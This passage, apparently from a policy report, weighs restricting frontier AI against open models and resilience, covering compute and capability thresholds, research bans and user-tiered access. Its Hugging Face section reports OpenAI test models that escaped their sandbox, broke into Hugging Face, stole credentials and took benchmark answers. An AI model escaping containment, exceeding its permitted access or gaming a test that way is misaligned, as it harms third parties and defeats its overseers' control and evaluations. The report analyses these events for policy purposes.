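If the coalition left its limits unchanged and algorithms improved threefold a year, then after a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP would produce as good a model as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP did at the start. Somebody with 16 chips could then train a model in a week, without telling anyone, that matched what was possible at the agreement's original limit. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, they could do so after two years.

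The draft lets the head of the coalition's technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency. The change lasts thirty days, after which the United States or China can veto it. If a limit has to fall every year, both governments would have to keep agreeing to lower it.

### Restricting research as well

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, rather than rely on lowering the limits indefinitely. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and the authors doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. Approved training runs could use only techniques on an official list, and governments would check on researchers through interviews, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers. The authors think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people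 have the necessary skills.

Steady progress would at least give some warning that the limits were becoming inadequate. The paper's greater concern is sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed about 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the rate of threefold a year. An entirely different way of building AI might need so little compute that the agreement would no longer work.

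Proponents admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The restrictions would also have to cover work that has nothing to do with misuse, since a more efficient training method is as useful for a hacking tool as for a medical model. Proponents would allow exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

### Banning traits instead of compute

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*,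 gave the bill little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. British lawmakers have a bill with the same aim, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

The American bill also covers systems that are not yet superintelligent. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. They include the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

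A limit like this doesn't have to be lowered as algorithms improve, because a model that can automate AI research is illegal however little compute was used to train it. But enforcement still gets harder, because officials would have to test more and more small models for the listed traits. A ban on possession could also apply to anyone who had downloaded a model that turned out to have one of those traits.

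The line may also be too low for a ban on future systems. In their announcement, quoted by Reason, the sponsors say today's models can both hack past restrictions and automate research. If they are right, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current products. People who want to stop AI before it can improve itself might welcome that, but it is a much bigger step than banning superintelligence. In November, Casar suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI.

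### Enforcement against ever smaller actors

Toner's main objection to denial is that the authorities must watch more people every year as a fixed capability gets cheaper. This applies to all of these proposals, but supporters can answer it in at least three ways.

Some supporters say they need only a few years. If AI advances very quickly, the world may soon change so much that it no longer matters whether a hobbyist can train a 2026 model in 2032. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they warn that it might not be enough and want an agreement that could last for decades. A short pause is easier to enforce because the limits have less time to fall. But someone who needs only five years is asking for a delay, like many of the supporters Toner questioned.

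Controls can also slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, as the research restrictions are supposed to do. If they cut the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to 1.2-fold, the hundredfold fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would take about 25 years instead of four. This would greatly weaken the objection, because the number of people to watch would grow slowly. Better hardware would still increase that number. If chip performance per dollar kept rising 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2023, the price of a cluster with the power of 16 H100s would fall from $500,000 to about $68,000 in five years.

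This second answer fits badly with the first. Fast progress at the frontier would make a few years enough, but the research restrictions would stop that progress. The restrictions would also have to work on AI systems that do research. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model can substantially automate AI development, limits on training are insufficient, and governments would need more invasive controls on how people use models. A year later, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Reason's article on the bill cites this estimate. The estimate does not show that AI can do all of the research alone, but it makes the 2025 draft look less sufficient than it did at the time.

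The third answer is that people cannot adapt to losing control of AI. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive large-scale misuse, but not a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with human survival. Stockpiles and backup generators would help little against it. They also expect superintelligence to produce at least one new weapon or other technology that is catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

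This last answer applies to superintelligence, but not to every dangerous capability. Nobody has built superintelligence, so there are no weights to steal or publish, and a ban can begin with the few organisations rich enough to try building it. Toner could therefore accept the answer for superintelligence and reject it for a hacking ability that is already in circulation.

### Whether the line may ever be relaxed

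Supporters of indefinite denial and supporters of the combined strategy can agree on largely the same frontier controls, including checking who uses the most dangerous abilities and tracking the largest computing clusters. They disagree about whether a model may later leave the restricted tier. The combined strategy allows this once society has prepared for the model.

*Superintelligence Strategy* sets no date for ending the controls on rogue actors, although its authors do not want the standoff between great powers to last for decades. By their own test, hacking ability would no longer qualify for denial if operators learned to repair infrastructure quickly enough to give defenders the advantage. The authors doubt that this will happen, whereas Toner wants governments to use the available time to try to achieve it.

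The American bill would end its pause on advanced AI once the new agency had rules, but its ban on superintelligence would not expire. Three rival proposals leave more to a regulator's judgment. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would have a new body in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. A regulator with that power could refuse a model one year and allow it the next.

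Scher and colleagues would lift their proposed restrictions under conditions that might include several years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single development project under global monitoring. World leaders could also require reductions in other dangers, including misuse. But better-defended hospitals and power grids would not be enough to justify lifting the restrictions, because the danger that mainly worries Scher and colleagues would remain.

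## The case for open models and resilience first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would give restriction a much smaller role than Toner does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the two computer scientists argue that AI is a powerful tool, like electricity or the internet, and that people can keep it under control without drastic policies. They expect its economic effects to take decades because companies and institutions are slow to change how they work.

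That slowness doesn't protect anyone from misuse, since a criminal can try a new model without reorganising a company first. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They want governments to invest in resilience and reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI.

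### Policies that help under many futures

People disagree deeply about what AI will become, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will settle the matter soon. They also distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from many past accidents, but nobody has a comparable record for AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

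They don't think a compromise would work either. Concentrating AI in a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would worsen the dangers that come from people using AI for their own ends. Spreading open models would do the reverse.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their own view of AI turned out to be wrong. They call these "no regret" policies and hope that people who fear superintelligence will support them too. Governments could protect the free press, hire more technical experts, build early-warning systems and encourage software developers to look for flaws with AI. They could also fund research on how criminals actually use AI, about which surprisingly little is known. Toner recommends some of the same policies.

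The disagreement is about open model releases, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want to encourage, to promote competition and equip defenders. They admit that this might make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is harder with this policy than with most, because a release is permanent.

They favour openness partly because they think safeguards inside a model can't do much. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. An attacker can split a crime into harmless-looking steps, such as reading public profiles and drafting messages, and use separate software to combine the results. A model trained to refuse all such steps would be useless to honest people. They would put the main defences in email filters, secure browsers and staff training.

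They also worry about relying on a few models. If thousands of products use the same one, a single flaw exposes them all, as when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if the main defence is to keep weights secret, one leak defeats it. This last objection is much stronger against denial alone than against the combined strategy, which assumes the weights will eventually get out.

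### When government action is extraordinary

The 2026 essay is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks the dangers of AI justify extraordinary government action, including restrictions on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor propose three criteria for judging how extraordinary an intervention is:

- It restricts people because of harm that officials expect, not harm that has occurred. This is harder to justify if a less restrictive alternative exists.
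- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention that meets more of these criteria needs a stronger justification. An episode in June 2026 arguably meets all three. According to the Stimson Center, Amazon told White House officials about a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos. The White House responded with export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all users because complying was too complicated.

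Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, because the core techniques are well known.

Advanced chips are the closest thing to one. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) notes that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates their production and depends on machines from one other company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly brought large numbers of Nvidia's chips into China, and Chinese manufacturers may eventually make their own. So chip controls can give a country a temporary lead, but they can't permanently stop the technology from spreading.

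Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that the powers would outlast the danger. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and executive branch decisions later undid the restrictions, and encryption now makes online banking possible. This example favors their side, since encryption mainly protects people. They also give a less favorable example, in which Americans accepted a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

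They challenge supporters of restriction to say where the restrictions would stop. Scher and colleagues give exact limits in FLOP, but these would have to keep falling, which is the sort of escalation Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

The case against restriction depends heavily on how long restriction can work. Narayanan and Kapoor say that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 12 months for open-weight models, depending on the capability. A hospital could prepare much more in twelve months than in three, so the case against restriction is weaker at the upper end of that range.

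### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger that releasing a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "marginal" means additional, not small. For example, a model that explains how a pathogen spreads may sound alarming, but it adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) turns this idea into a procedure. An analyst first specifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then works out how much danger exists without open models and how well current defences deal with it. The analyst needs these answers to estimate how much danger open models add. The last steps are to ask how easily defenders could adapt and to state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues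 checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of this analysis.

The procedure leads to different conclusions for different dangers. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers and defenders had long had free tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made it much easier for people without technical skills to produce such images and had already caused clear harm.

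Marginal risk is also an argument against restricting models whose equivalents will soon be available anyway. Suppose an open model would enable ten additional successful attacks a month, but another company will publish an equally capable model in three months. Releasing the first model now would add about 30 attacks. If the equivalent were three years away, the release would add about 360, so restricting the same model would prevent twelve times as many attacks.

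The weakness of this reasoning is that every release changes what the next one is compared with. If each release is allowed to add 10% to the existing risk, ten releases could multiply it by about 2.6, although none looks serious by itself. Bengio and colleagues warn about this accumulation. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes a similar complaint about gpt-oss, which OpenAI released after deciding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

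A comparison on the day of release can also miss later harm, because users can retrain an open model and remove its protections. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends setting conditions that trigger a new comparison. It also notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools, so developers often invoke marginal risk without measuring it.

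The low estimate for hacking now needs particular caution. Kapoor and colleagues made it when they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find flaws automatically. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) reported that researchers had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The use of such models in attacks is no longer hypothetical, but one attack doesn't show how much they added.

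### Defenders outside the selected group

A company that restricts a model has to choose who may use it. Large software companies and banks are obvious choices, but much of the software they depend on comes from small teams and volunteers. If attackers get a similar model elsewhere, the people who maintain that software may be the last to have one.

The Chinese company Z.ai made this argument when it announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote, and there must also be "an open shield". Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai's Open Source Shield programme would audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access to the model for defensive work. The company says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws.

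Z.ai still imposed some restrictions. It held back the weights for about two weeks of safety testing, gave selected security partners access first, and planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. It acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once it published the weights.

A month earlier, defenders ran into a practical problem with closed models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, found an AI agent inside its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software. It then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of internal computers over a weekend.

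The security team wanted AI to help reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team then ran Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2, on the company's own computers. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials had to leave the company.

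The intruder was a set of OpenAI models. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing their hacking skills with many of the usual safeguards switched off. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release. They found an unknown flaw in the software meant to isolate them, reached the internet and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then broke in and took the answers from its database.

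The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that safeguards can lock out legitimate defenders in an emergency. It also shows that a model can do damage while it is still in the restricted tier. But it doesn't show that defenders need every strong model to be open. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted users abilities it withholds from the public. If it had done so before the attack, the safeguards might not have stopped Hugging Face's investigation. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers, but says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

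Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that open source is the fastest way to equip every defender (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, though that doesn't make him wrong. Nvidia responded to the incident by forming an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* regards this mostly as lobbying. OpenAI has a commercial interest too, because it sells access to closed models. Its president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch of GLM-5.3 by warning that such open models would probably accelerate threats significantly, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

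Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders. He says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in its test, so the lack of refusals that made the model useful to Hugging Face is equally useful to criminals.

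Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders have absorbed similar tools before. Anyone could download fuzzers, which could find software flaws on a scale no human could match, but they became mainly defensive tools. Defenders had better access to the systems they were testing, and the security industry paid for much of the development. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

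More openness doesn't solve the staff shortages that keep many hospitals from using a free model, and governments have been slow to help. Narayanan and Kapoor blame a political system in which too many people can block action, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. The Stimson Center adds that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the American cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027. If governments can't organise resilience, putting it first may leave people unprotected without delaying the spread of the most capable AI.

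### Power, privacy and political freedom

Some supporters would want open models even if they did nothing for security. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, makes the political case in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. He asks readers to imagine a dissident using AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses a company's online service, the company can read her requests, and a government might demand them or a spy might steal them. She can keep her plans on her own computer by running an open model there.

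Gladstein adds that closed models usually require payment from a reliable bank, which excludes billions of people. Activists he has worked with have used AI to build online museums about political prisoners and tools to help prisoners' families. He concedes that models small enough to run on a phone are not yet powerful enough to be the personal assistants activists need.

Concentrated control is a danger in democracies too. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it secretly switched users to a weaker model when their requests looked like attempts at distillation. Researchers objected, and within two days the company apologised and made the switch visible. The Stimson Center argues that the American export controls gave other countries a reason to choose Chinese models, because Washington could cut off American ones at any time.

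Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that the company that builds such a powerful model shouldn't be the only one to judge how to govern it, however good its intentions. It proposes remedies including independent audits, compulsory disclosure of how models perform and paid access for outside researchers. A government could require all of these for a closed model, so the argument doesn't necessarily call for publishing the weights.

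Kapoor and colleagues think open weights help because many more people can decide how a model should behave and study it for themselves. They also note that open models don't make the chip industry more competitive, and that outsiders still can't do some kinds of research without the training data. The industry nevertheless likes to compare open models to open-source software. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by more than 150 companies, points out that open-source software now supports most of the internet.

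These are strong arguments against banning open models altogether, but weaker arguments against delaying the release of the most dangerous ones. Gladstein's dissident needs a private and competent assistant, but it doesn't need the most advanced hacking abilities. Under the combined strategy, she could run last year's model while companies used the newest one to repair their software. She would be worse off if the delay grew from months to years, or if a government used safety as an excuse to restrict every model it could not monitor.

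### Releases that nobody can take back

Kapoor and colleagues accept that releasing weights is irreversible. Supporters of openness have played this down. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* argues that developers can revoke access only from their own customers, and that the attackers people fear were never customers. This is a good reply if attackers already have an equivalent model, but if they don't, keeping the weights private may deny them the capability without any need to revoke access.

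Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, rejects a general ban on open models but wants governments to review them like closed ones. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that a government could still prohibit a dangerous model after its release. Hosting sites and cloud companies would have to remove it, making it harder for ordinary people to find. American law wouldn't easily reach companies and users abroad, so he also wants cooperation with China. His proposal could reduce casual misuse but probably wouldn't stop a determined group that had already downloaded the weights.

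Resilience also depends on someone noticing a capability in time, and developers of open models often don't test thoroughly. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026. Only one met all of their proposed evaluation standards, and most met none. Even a developer that tests its model may be surprised by what it can do. Z.ai writes on the download page for *GLM-5.3* that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

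So far, restricted models have provided some of the warning. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so even defenders who couldn't use Mythos could see what capabilities were coming. If closed models weren't ahead of open ones, defenders might learn about a new danger at the same time as attackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that resilience shouldn't depend much on prediction. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that institutions need to react quickly to unforeseen effects instead of relying on forecasts or trying to prevent all harm. Their argument is more convincing for ransomware than for an engineered pathogen, because a hospital with good backups can recover from ransomware.

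### What they would accept at the frontier

In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept more control than their general position might suggest. They consider testing before release a relatively mild intervention that could give defenders more time if governments do it well. They call export controls on chips modest, and say that restricting advanced systems might help in the short run. They also support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. But they oppose a lasting licensing system that would let a government decide which models people may publish.

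The Stimson Center also accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the alarm about an open equivalent of the model "misguided", though he was unsure how much special expertise had gone into Mythos.

Toner could agree with most of this, but she would disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor if a restricted model was about to become public and the hospitals were still unprepared. Her strategy allows governments to try to extend the delay in a limited way. Narayanan and Kapoor would want governments to spend that effort on the hospitals, because they expect any extension to be short and each new control to make the next one easier to demand.

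## Drawing the boundary by compute, capability or user

Anyone who wants to restrict some AI systems, even for a few months, needs a rule for deciding which ones. The rule can depend on how much compute went into training a model, on what the model can do in tests, or on who is using it. Governments have mostly chosen compute, while developers rely on tests and on checking their users.

### The compute thresholds in law

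A compute threshold draws the boundary at a set number of training FLOP. Its main advantage is that a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this threshold, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text consolidated to 27 July). The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk because of its capabilities, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

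The developer of such a model has to evaluate it, test it against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also order a company to withdraw a model, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). But it can act only on problems it knows about, and Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

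California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer above the threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

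New York's RAISE Act draws the same boundary. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers details such as the company's owners and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registering a business than to getting a drug approved.

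None of these compute thresholds by itself keeps a model from the public. GPT-4 passed the EU threshold in 2023, and anyone could subscribe to it. The laws use compute to decide which developers officials should watch, and only the EU law also lets officials block a model that turns out to be dangerous.

### What a compute threshold misses

A fixed compute threshold catches more models every year. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) expected tens of models to pass the European threshold within months. Epoch AI's estimates of rising budgets and cheaper chips imply that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, many of the models above a threshold set at the leading model's compute will be quite ordinary three years later, and the threshold would have to be more than a hundred times higher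 to single out the leaders.

Some capable models fall below the European compute threshold. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse. Meta used 30.8 million chip hours, while DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million on weaker chips. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the threshold, and the Llama model is over it. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but a regulator who relied on them would presume a systemic risk only in the less efficient Llama model.

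Sanderson and colleagues measure such savings as a compute-equivalent gain. If an older method needs C_b operations to reach some level of performance and a newer one needs C_e, the gain is

CEG = C_b / C_e.

They estimate the gain from the transformer at between 20 and 50, but only in large training runs. In small ones, older designs could be more efficient. They call an advance like this compute-dependent. Other advances help at every scale, including rotary embeddings, which tell the model where each word is in a text. In experiments with small language models of two sizes, combining these compute-independent advances gave a gain of up to 3.5.

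If that gain carried over to a frontier model, a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could shrink to about 3.4 × 10²⁵, well below the American thresholds, with no loss of ability. The test models were tiny, so the gain might not carry over. The study also partly supports compute limits, since many of the biggest advances help only developers with a lot of hardware.

A compute threshold that counts only the original training run also misses improvements from further training. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) and the download page for *GLM-5.3* both report that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all of the improvement to post-training. The two models would have the same compute count under such a threshold, although GLM-5.3 is more than twice as good at exploiting software flaws.

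The actual laws are better than that, because California and New York count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the European figure is cumulative. But the extra compute may not push a model over the threshold. Z.ai's download page for GLM-5.3 gives no figure for training compute, but a common rule of thumb allows an estimate. Training takes about six operations per token (a word or part of a word) for each parameter used to process it. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion parameters at a time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so its original training would have reached the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 42 trillion tokens and the American threshold of 10²⁶ after about 420 trillion. The model is therefore probably below the American threshold and could be on either side of the European one.

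Even with an exact count of the compute used, a regulator wouldn't know what it was for. A million chip hours of practising break-ins add as much to the total as a million of translating poetry.

Distillation can also keep a model's own training compute low. An earlier New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act had a separate category for distilled models, but the rewritten definition leaves it out. California's legislators foresaw the general problem, writing in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

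Small models may already be enough for some kinds of harm. In *Small models, big threats*, the RAND researcher Puri (2026) collected test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then broke past cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images into tasks such as writing posts or generating audio, and measured the computing power needed to do them with models of under 30 billion parameters. A single older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple desktop could run most of the campaigns. Ten of the older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, could run any of them.

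These results concern the hardware needed to run a model, and even a small model may have required long and expensive training. Puri also concedes that developers may tune models to score well on tests, and that nobody has fully proved that models of this size could carry out the campaigns. But his comparison with legitimate work reveals a serious problem with simply lowering the limits. Predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and training a shop's recommendation system all took more computing than any of the campaigns, so a limit low enough to block the campaigns would also block this legitimate work.

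Some improvements, which Goemans and colleagues call non-model gains, need no further training. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Goemans and colleagues also cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Almost none of this counts towards a training-compute threshold, because it happens after the developer has finished training the model and often on somebody else's computers.

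### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is based on what a model has been shown to be able to do, so in principle it covers a dangerous model of any size. Most existing thresholds of this kind are in the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the twelve frameworks published by then.

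They say that under such a framework, the company should first decide how much risk it will accept. It should then choose a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and a matching standard of protection, such as how well its safeguards resist attack. If a model reaches the danger score, the protection has to meet the standard. If it doesn't, the company has to stop development or release until it does.

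Companies' actual frameworks are much looser. Stelling and colleagues scored them against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining the risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on unmeasurable words like "severe". The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score, and some have since revised their frameworks. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which makes the commitments more serious but also gives lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

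A threshold can be absolute or relative. Anthropic uses a relative one for its public model Claude Fable 5, which it tries to block from finding "vulnerabilities that are not easily found by other widely available models". The company gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. Tricking a model into finding it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been a serious breach. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would give an attacker nothing new.

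California's law, by contrast, doesn't count information as a catastrophic risk if people can get much the same from a public source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore disregard a recipe that is on Wikipedia, but not one that is available only from somebody else's open-weight model. This rule prevents each release from making the next one look harmless, but a developer may have to treat an ability as dangerous even after everyone has it.

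Crossing a capability threshold can lead a company to restrict who uses a model, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI announced the model on 5 November 2026 and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026), it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI agent can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor scored 32.1%. OpenAI says the model also helped find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Despite the rating, OpenAI still offered the model to selected security customers, with extra safeguards.

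### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold is only as reliable as the test used to measure it, and the result can depend on how much time the model gets. GLM-5.3 solved 105 ExploitGym tasks when Z.ai allowed two hours for each and 130 when it allowed six. If a regulator had set the line at 120, the model would have exceeded it only with the six-hour limit. Real attackers can take weeks, far longer than either limit.

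What a model can do also depends on its tools. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and Goemans and colleagues describe it as the first AI agent of its kind to discover an unknown flaw in real software. A tester who had only asked the model questions could easily have underestimated it. Developers try to build good tools for their tests, but thousands of outsiders will try more combinations of tools after release than one company can beforehand. A model might also hide an ability during testing, which Stelling and colleagues list among the reasons AI is harder to manage than older dangerous technologies.

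Developers may not know which abilities to test for. Z.ai set out to teach GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, and was surprised that the model could also exploit them. A developer that tests only for the abilities it meant to teach would miss such an ability.

Retesting a model when somebody invents a better tool helps only if the company still hosts the model and can tighten access. Goemans and colleagues would therefore add rules for people who build systems on top of models and for the cloud companies that run them. These rules might catch a criminal who rents a thousand chips, but not one who runs a downloaded model on a good desktop computer.

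### One model for two groups of users

Hacking is especially hard to restrict by capability, because defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their own systems, and a tester's request to an AI model may look exactly like an attacker's. Restricting access by user lets a developer help the tester while refusing the attacker.

Anthropic does this by offering one underlying model in two versions. The public can use Claude Fable 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to it, and a weaker model handles the ones they flag. Vetted defenders can use Claude Mythos 5, which has the model's full hacking ability. Anyone who can pay can therefore use the model's ordinary abilities, with Anthropic still able to watch for abuse, while the most dangerous abilities stay in the restricted version.

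The classifiers sort security requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses include ransomware and sabotaging power or water supplies. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to block all of these.
- High-risk uses include penetration testing and writing exploits. Security professionals do this work every day, but Fable 5 blocks it until Anthropic has better ways to limit it to people it trusts.
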